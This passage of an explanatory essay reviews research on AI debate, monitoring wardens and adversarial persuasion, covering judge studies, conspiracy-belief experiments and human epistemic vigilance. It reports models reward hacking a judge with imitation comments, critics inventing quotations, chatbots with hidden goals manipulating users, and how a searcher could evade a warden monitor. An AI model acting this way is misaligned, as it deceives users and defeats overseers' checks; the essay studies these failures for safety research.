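3. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things.
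4. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each system does best by being honest.

Suppose two debaters are asked how many prime numbers there are below a million, and one gives a false total. That debater must then say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one is false, and the opponent points out a false one. The first debater then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds only one number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

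Irving and colleagues use this kind of argument to show how much a judge could gain, in theory, from hearing an opponent. A judge who can make only quick checks and hears one side can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

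For debate to work, the opponent must know which half contains the false count. Obfuscated arguments defeat debate because the opponent doesn't know where the error is. Prover-estimator debate is designed to remove the need for this knowledge.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small test in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had an honest player and a lying player take turns choosing the pixels. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the digits when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when it did not. Requiring this commitment helped, perhaps because it kept the liar from switching to whichever false digit the pixels best supported.

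People are less predictable judges. Irving and colleagues worried that belief bias would lead judges to accept a false statement they already believed, whatever the opposing debater said. They were less worried about a debater taking control of a judge's mind, because they doubted that one short sentence could do it, and a longer attempt would give the opponent a chance to point it out.

### Experiments on debate with human judges

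In Parrish and colleagues' first study, writers provided extracts and also wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the right answer and for a wrong one. The arguments did not make people more accurate, and a quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted them.

Each writer had argued without responding to the other side, so Parrish and colleagues next hired ten professional writers to add counter-arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for doing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. Under the first scoring system, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without any arguments and 72.2% of the time with arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

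In both studies, judges could look through the story themselves, so they needed the arguments less. Michael and colleagues let judges see only the quotations that debaters chose to reveal, and software marked those quotations as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

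Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of conversations with a single adviser. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. The difference was larger for wrong answers that someone defended, which judges accepted in 16% of debates, where one side always defends the wrong answer, and in 40% of the conversations where the adviser did.

In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get important evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to supply that evidence, but in 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence when it was needed. More quotation doesn't explain the advantage of debate, since single advisers quoted more of the story than debaters did.

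The study had only 19 participants, six of them members of the research team, and the researchers introduced the single adviser months after the debates began. It also found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with one GPT-4 adviser. GPT-4 quoted less, often repeated itself, and argued poorly for wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the study used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished debate.

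The judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. In the finished debates, they were at least 75% sure on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Declining to decide the rest would have halved their error rate.

### Why more persuasive debaters can help

Khan and colleagues found that language models judging debates were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if persuasive arguments exploit evaluators' weaknesses. The study compared 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection among candidate arguments. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, their accuracy fell as the adviser became more persuasive.

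The scoring system explains how both can happen. Khan and colleagues rated persuasiveness on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players. If a debater has rating *E*_C when defending the correct answer and *E*_I when defending an incorrect one, the judge picks the correct answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_I-E_C)/400}}$$

The judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two sides' ratings. If selection raises both by 200 points, accuracy stays the same. If the two sides start level and selection raises the honest side by 200 points and the dishonest side by 100, accuracy rises from 50% to 64%. When a single adviser defends the wrong answer, selection still makes the adviser 100 points more persuasive, but there is no opponent whose gain can offset this.

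In Khan and colleagues' debates, selecting arguments from a pool of candidates helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. A larger pool probably helps most when there is good evidence to find, and the story contains more good evidence for the right answer. The models may also have been bad at defending wrong answers because their earlier training had encouraged honesty. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

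Debaters needed a way to prove what the story said, so software marked each quotation that matched the text, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues note that without this, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell which version was true. The improvement from 60% to 88% combines the effects of the quotations and of having debaters oppose each other. The improvement over a single adviser is a better measure of the effect of opposition, because both conditions had verified quotations and the same total word limit.

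The search was also weak. Choosing one argument from 16 is only four bits of selection, so the experiment doesn't show which side would gain more from a search through a million candidates. Michael and colleagues point out that their debaters may have missed some dishonest strategies.

### Training models through debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, applied much stronger selection, although their judge was a language model. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The judge did not know the correct answers. It read only the solution in one version, and also read a short critique in the other. They trained the same model to write both solutions and critiques, and rewarded it more for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

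Without critiques, the reward kept rising while accuracy eventually fell. The model learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them less than a third of the way through training. With critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without critiques and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain at the peak was small, but with critiques accuracy also stayed near its peak. That matters when the right answers are unknown, because researchers then can't tell when to stop training.

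However, the critic was also searching for ways to persuade the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the model reply to the critique made that judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which the critic exploited the judge.

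### Splitting a question into simple parts

Paul Christiano has proposed that a group answer a hard question together, with each member reading only a very short message. A member can divide the question in that message into simpler ones, send them to other members and combine the answers. Members can also pass on material without reading it. If the messages are short enough, perhaps none of them can mislead a reader, however long an attacker searches for one that does. The length limit also makes it harder for a member who has accepted a harmful argument to pass it on to the rest.

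The messages would have to be very short. Christiano guesses that the largest safe number of possible messages is between 10⁸ and 10³⁰. If messages can be any sequence of words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, the lower limit allows two words and the upper limit about seven. Ordinary English is more predictable than random words, so the same limits allow about 10 and 38 words of normal text.

Some informal evidence suggests that people can judge a whole from very small parts. Irving and colleagues played a game in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. Each debater could reveal one pixel to the judge, who saw nothing else of the photograph. They found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, because the honest debater could keep asking about details until the liar's story stopped making sense. But this wasn't a formal experiment, and the judge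 could follow the whole conversation.

Members who see only fragments can't use knowledge that depends on seeing the whole. For example, a translator chooses a word partly by the tone of the surrounding paragraph, often without being able to say why. Wei Dai has pointed out that such a group would not reason as a person does. With only 10⁸ possible messages, one could in principle write down in advance how a member would answer each one. The group could then do only what people had worked out how to do with such a table, and nobody knows how to answer many questions that way.

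Some flaws also appear only when the parts of an argument are read together. Consider the argument that evolution is a theory, a theory is an unconfirmed guess, and so evolution is only an unconfirmed guess. If two evaluators each checked one premise, neither would notice that "theory" had changed its meaning. A search could therefore target misleading arguments whose parts are all harmless on their own, and keeping messages short would not be enough to prevent this.

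### Warnings from a third party

A language model can also watch a conversation and warn the person being persuaded. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions with help from a chatbot, such as which of three funds to invest in. For two of the decisions, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund that paid it a higher fee. For some participants, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and sent them private advice when it suspected manipulation. The warden was weaker than the chatbot and couldn't block its messages.

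The chatbot achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Some people might have made the same choice without any persuasion, so these figures don't measure manipulation alone. The warden reduced the chatbot's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four decisions. In the fourth, choosing between two job candidates, the reduction was 19 points and could be due to chance.

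The warden reduced manipulation by 35 points. When the chatbot was honest, it reduced the share of people who made the right decision by only 8.6 points, so people did not simply become suspicious of everything. Still, the warden made some serious mistakes, such as treating ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering and making some investors too worried about the worst outcome.

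The 8.6 points matter more if most chatbots are honest. Suppose that 5% of conversations are manipulative and that all bad decisions are equally harmful. In 1,000 conversations, the warden would prevent about 18 bad decisions and cause about 82. It would do more good than harm only if at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. A warden that intervened only when manipulation was nearly certain might do better.

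Wachowiak and colleagues did not test a chatbot trained to get past the warden. A searcher with a copy of the warden could try many messages on it and send only those that raise no warning. Participants' trust in the warden averaged 3.9 out of 5, so a searcher who could influence its advice would have a second way to mislead them.

### Several evaluators

Irving and colleagues suggest that a majority vote of several judges may be better than one judge. Suppose each of nine judges accepts 20% of arguments for false claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority accepts about 2% of these arguments. A searcher would need about 50 attempts on average to find one that succeeds, instead of five.

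Now suppose that 10% of the arguments fool everyone and that the judges' remaining mistakes are unrelated. Each judge still accepts 20%, but the majority accepts slightly more than 10%, and adding more judges can't bring that rate below 10%. The searcher needs only about ten attempts, and nearly every argument that succeeds fools everyone. Iyengar's language models shared mistakes in this way when they judged mathematics.

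A panel of judges might correct some of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues found in debates. In 38% of these mistakes, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Such lapses probably differ from judge to judge, so a vote should remove many of them. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, which other judges might well share. Belief bias is similar, since judges who already believe a false conclusion tend to accept the same bad arguments for it. A panel whose members have different beliefs and training would protect better against these shared mistakes, provided they vote before they hear each other's opinions.

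## Where people differ from classifiers

A person who reads an argument can stop, ask someone else or leave the question open, while an image classifier returns a label for whatever picture it receives. In 2018, Wei Dai, Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano discussed online how much differences like these weaken the comparison between people and classifiers.

### The 2018 exchange

Dai noted that machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to think that people's values were free of similar problems. He warned that even an AI system sincerely trying to help people might give them moral or philosophical arguments that were extremely persuasive but wrong.

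Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. But people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, which should help them notice when something is trying to mislead them.

Dai agreed that people have a safety mechanism of this kind, because they feel confused when intuition and explicit reasoning disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, where people reason towards a conclusion they want. A person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thought the mechanism might often protect people from each other but would probably fail under heavier optimisation, meaning a stronger search. He suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where people had already bypassed it.

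Shah accepted that explicit reasoning probably has something like adversarial examples too, but he pointed out that classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data, while explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. That success is good evidence that people can handle unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence about adversarial arguments, because much of it came on problems such as building bridges, where nobody was choosing the inputs to cause mistakes.

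Christiano asked what the analogy adds to the claim that people behave badly on some inputs, which few people dispute. He thought the details of the problem and the available solutions were quite different for people and classifiers. Dai replied that the analogy had changed his view of how common the bad inputs are. He had thought of human errors as like software bugs, which appear in rare cases, but now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs and badly everywhere around it.

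If bad inputs are rare, a searcher needs many attempts to find one, and people can make real progress by learning to recognise each kind. If they are everywhere, almost any search will find one, and learning to recognise one kind leaves plenty of others. None of the three offered a measurement that would decide between these views.

### The missing original

Researchers can measure how often an image classifier's correct answers lie close to errors by taking many ordinary photographs and counting how many it would misclassify after some small change. For classifiers without special training, the proportion is nearly 100%.

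Most arguments have no unaltered original. An essay claiming that vaccines cause autism isn't a slightly altered copy of a sound essay, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two essays. This makes Dai's claim hard to test on arguments.

Some misleading arguments, however, are altered versions of sound ones. The trick proof that 1 = 0, for example, differs from correct algebra in one step. An experimenter could take 100 sound arguments, change one step in each so that it leads to a false conclusion, and count how many readers accept that conclusion. This would measure how often a small change to a sound argument misleads readers, but it would not cover arguments that a searcher writes from scratch.

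A small change to a picture also keeps the attack hidden, and researchers have looked for an equivalent for text. An attacker can fool a program that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable by replacing some words with near-synonyms, but anyone who compares the two versions will notice the difference. Morris and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the text should instead not make readers suspect that a computer has altered it, as Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) describe in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*.

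Many attacks on text classifiers make changes that people notice or that obscure the original meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts altered by nine methods. Readers thought a computer had altered 60% of these texts, compared with 21% of the originals, and could pick out 45% of the changed words. They understood the original meaning of about 72% of the altered texts and 89% of the originals, according to *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a summary of the study.

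Tonni and colleagues found less suspicion when they asked readers to rate it on a scale. Readers scored film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the review and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The original reviews averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. The most effective of the four attacks cut a classifier's accuracy from 91% to 16%, but the reviews it altered averaged only 2.24, which was not reliably different from the originals.

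These readers were looking for clumsy wording, which a language model can easily avoid. Readers of an argument would instead have to suspect that it is misleading. An experimenter could compare how often readers suspect arguments for false claims with how often they suspect arguments for true ones. If the rates are equal, readers' suspicions don't protect them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. In the first experiment, participants rated the models on both sides as about equally unbiased, and rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5) than the arguments against them (3.84). Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were similarly poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

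An argument can mislead people even if it makes them suspicious, since they may accept it anyway. Suspicion matters mainly because it can prompt them to check the argument.

### What makes the evaluator wrong

A reader can be wrong about a disputed fact even if nobody yet knows the answer, but it is less clear what being wrong about values would mean. One participant in the 2018 discussion asked how someone's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard. On this view, an argument that persuades someone to care about something new has changed their values without misleading them.

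Dai answered that a value with a deep philosophical justification, or one learned in childhood about familiar situations, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thought that people's reactions to very unfamiliar situations might be closer to the cosmic ray case. He also suggested that ineffective charities might exploit the part of the brain that judges how much good a person is doing. The charity example is easier to settle than most because the donor, who wants to help, is making a factual mistake about how much her donation helps.

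What a person would think after fuller reflection is a natural but fallible standard for mistakes that aren't factual, because reflection involves considering more arguments, which can also mislead. Suppose a woman reads a persuasive essay arguing that animals' interests matter as much as people's. It leads her to other authors who agree, and after a year she is sure the essay was right. If she had started with an essay on the other side, she might have read different authors and become just as sure of the opposite. Since her reflection might support whichever essay she read first, it can't show which essay is misleading.

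A stricter standard would call an argument misleading only if a listener would reject it after hearing the best arguments on all sides, in any order. The verdict would then not depend on the order, but some questions about values would be left without an answer. On those questions, no argument would count as adversarial, however heavily someone had selected it for persuasiveness. That seems better than counting every persuasive argument about values as an attack, or letting the experimenter's values decide.

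People may recognise a bad argument only after it has harmed them. Another participant in the discussion overlooked this delay in arguing that the problem has no solution if people can never identify the cases in which their values go wrong, and that if they can, their complete values were never vulnerable. Someone might join a cult, give away their savings and recognise years later that the arguments had misled them, when that judgement can no longer protect them.

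For factual claims, an experiment can imitate fuller reflection. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a model argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants then learned that it had misled them, and a model rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale after the rebuttal, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Participants therefore seem to have accepted the arguments at first and rejected them on fuller examination.

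But the correction was also a persuasive conversation, and people may have believed whichever argument they heard last. In a later experiment, participants also received corrections after a model had argued against the theory, and their belief in it remained lower. This suggests that the corrections did more than cancel the effect of the earlier conversation. A better test would let participants question both sides and look up sources before giving a final answer.

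### Epistemic vigilance

People also protect themselves by considering who is speaking. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue on evolutionary grounds that humans have a set of mental abilities for avoiding misinformation from others. If listeners usually lost out by believing what they were told, they would stop listening, and communication would break down. People therefore consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether a claim fits what they already believe.

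Mercier (2020) argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much less gullible than many assume. He argues that most propaganda and advertising changes few minds, and that people often don't act on the strange beliefs they profess. He also expects people who can't evaluate a message properly to fall back on what they already believe. A classifier has no earlier opinion about a picture to fall back on. If Mercier is right, tiring or distracting someone should usually make them harder to persuade.

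In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the third experiment, the model was right in the first four conversations for some participants and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth conversation, it argued against whichever correct answer the participant had been most confident about. The table shows how many people it persuaded to switch to the wrong answer.

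| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers were much less easily persuaded by a model with a bad record. Without that feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference to how easily they were persuaded. The model still talked 48% of people out of their correct answers after being wrong four times in a row, even though people had started with an average confidence of 95% in those answers. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask for advice on things they don't know, and often find out late or never whether the advice was right.

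These participants were students with little at stake, and they were not supposed to look anything up. Conversations in the first experiment lasted just over a minute on average. People would probably be more careful about a decision that mattered to them. On the other hand, nobody had searched for the most persuasive arguments, and the model wrote its replies as the conversation went along.

Existing beliefs gave some protection. The more confident participants were in their original answers, the less likely they were to change them.

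People may also accept a claim without acting on it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social-media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. When models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all substantially increased belief in the theories when they argued for them. But willingness to post in favour rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and did not detectably change with Gemini.

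Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false, because sharing it could harm their reputation. This fits Mercier's view that people often don't act on what they say they believe. But the posts were imaginary, and concern for reputation doesn't protect people when they act in private. Someone who wouldn't defend a medical conspiracy theory in public might still refuse a vaccine because of it.

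### The cost of being hard to persuade

A person who never changes their mind is immune to adversarial arguments but also can't learn from good ones. Dai noticed that this puts careful people at a disadvantage. People who think they need no further moral development can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change their values, but if people who are unsure of their values did the same, they would lose the chance to improve them. Stubbornness doesn't even reliably protect against invented evidence, as the stubborn simulated juror showed.

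Distrusting a source can also lead people to reject its good advice. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the model argued for the correct answer in half of the final conversations. Its true claims did worse relative to its false ones when it had previously always been wrong than when it had been right half the time. Participants may have learned to reject whatever the bad adviser said. Jones and colleagues are cautious about this result because they found no overall difference between true and false claims.

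Vigilance therefore protects people well only if it is selective. Mercier can cite experiments such as those of Trouche and colleagues, in which people who thought they were judging someone else's arguments rejected bad ones more often than good ones. The evolutionary argument is less reassuring, because communication can be worth having on average even if some kinds of false argument nearly always succeed. People's defences also developed against speakers who could try only a few arguments and often had to face the same listeners again, so they may work less well against a program that tries thousands of arguments on strangers.

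### Whether true claims are easier to argue for

People would have some protection even against a strong search for persuasive arguments if arguments for true claims were generally more convincing than arguments for false ones. True claims usually have more good evidence behind them, but someone arguing for a false claim can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that accurate arguments can change people's minds. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker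 rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The psychologist Robbie Sutton noted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory afterwards.

*Science*, which published the article, later warned readers about its data. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the article and the published analysis used different rules for excluding participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The main finding still seems sound. The corrected version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, released in September 2026, covers 2,044 people and again gives a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students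 had also reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Rebuttals of well-known conspiracy theories are easy to find, which may have helped the model. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments on theories about events that had just happened: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In the first, the conversations left belief 0.38 standard deviations lower than in the comparison groups, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The model did this partly by encouraging people to think critically and be cautious. Someone arguing against a false claim may therefore succeed without much evidence, by persuading people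 that it is too early to conclude anything.

These experiments show that models can argue effectively against false claims, but not whether arguing for false claims is harder. In 2026, Costello and colleagues tested arguments for and against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

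| Model | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When models were free to invent evidence, arguing against the theories was no more effective on average than arguing for them, but it produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it. The scale may explain part of this difference, because belief started at 55 on average and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

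The true side had a clear advantage when GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the arguments became much less effective. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, its arguments still had 64% of their earlier effect. It could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

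Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign that inaccurate claims made models more persuasive about politics. The subject may explain the difference, because both sides of an argument about taxes can cite many true facts, but few true facts support the claim that the moon landing was fake.

GPT-5.2 was an exception. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. This shows that a capable model can resist such instructions, but the drop came from the model's behavior and doesn't suggest that people would have resisted arguments for the theory.

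Jones and colleagues found that people's prior knowledge also matters. The table compares how often advisers persuaded participants who disagreed with them.

| Question and adviser | Adviser's answer was true | Adviser's answer was false |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure; language model (first experiment) | 76% | 82% |
| Participant confident; language model, first conversation (first two experiments) | 84% | 57% |
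| Participant confident; language model (fourth experiment) | 78% | 63% |
| Participant confident; human adviser (fourth experiment) | 65% | 33% |

True answers had no advantage when participants were unsure. They did better when participants were confident, although the language model's advantage in the fourth experiment could be due to chance. People who are confident and right probably have more knowledge to defend their answer with than people who are confident and wrong. In the third experiment, true answers had no advantage when the model only stated the answer, so the advantage seems to come from the explanation or discussion.

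Human advisers were also worse at arguing for answers they had reason to doubt. Advisers assigned the opposite of their original answer succeeded 74% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 26% when it was false. Advisers who argued for their own answer succeeded 56% of the time when it was true and 43% when it was false. Some of truth's advantage in ordinary conversation may therefore come from people's difficulty in arguing well for something they think is false. A language model may not have this difficulty.

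In the final conversations of the fourth experiment, advisers argued for true and false answers about equally often. If the split had been exactly equal, about 66% of the answers that human advisers persuaded people to adopt would have been true, compared with 55% for the language model.
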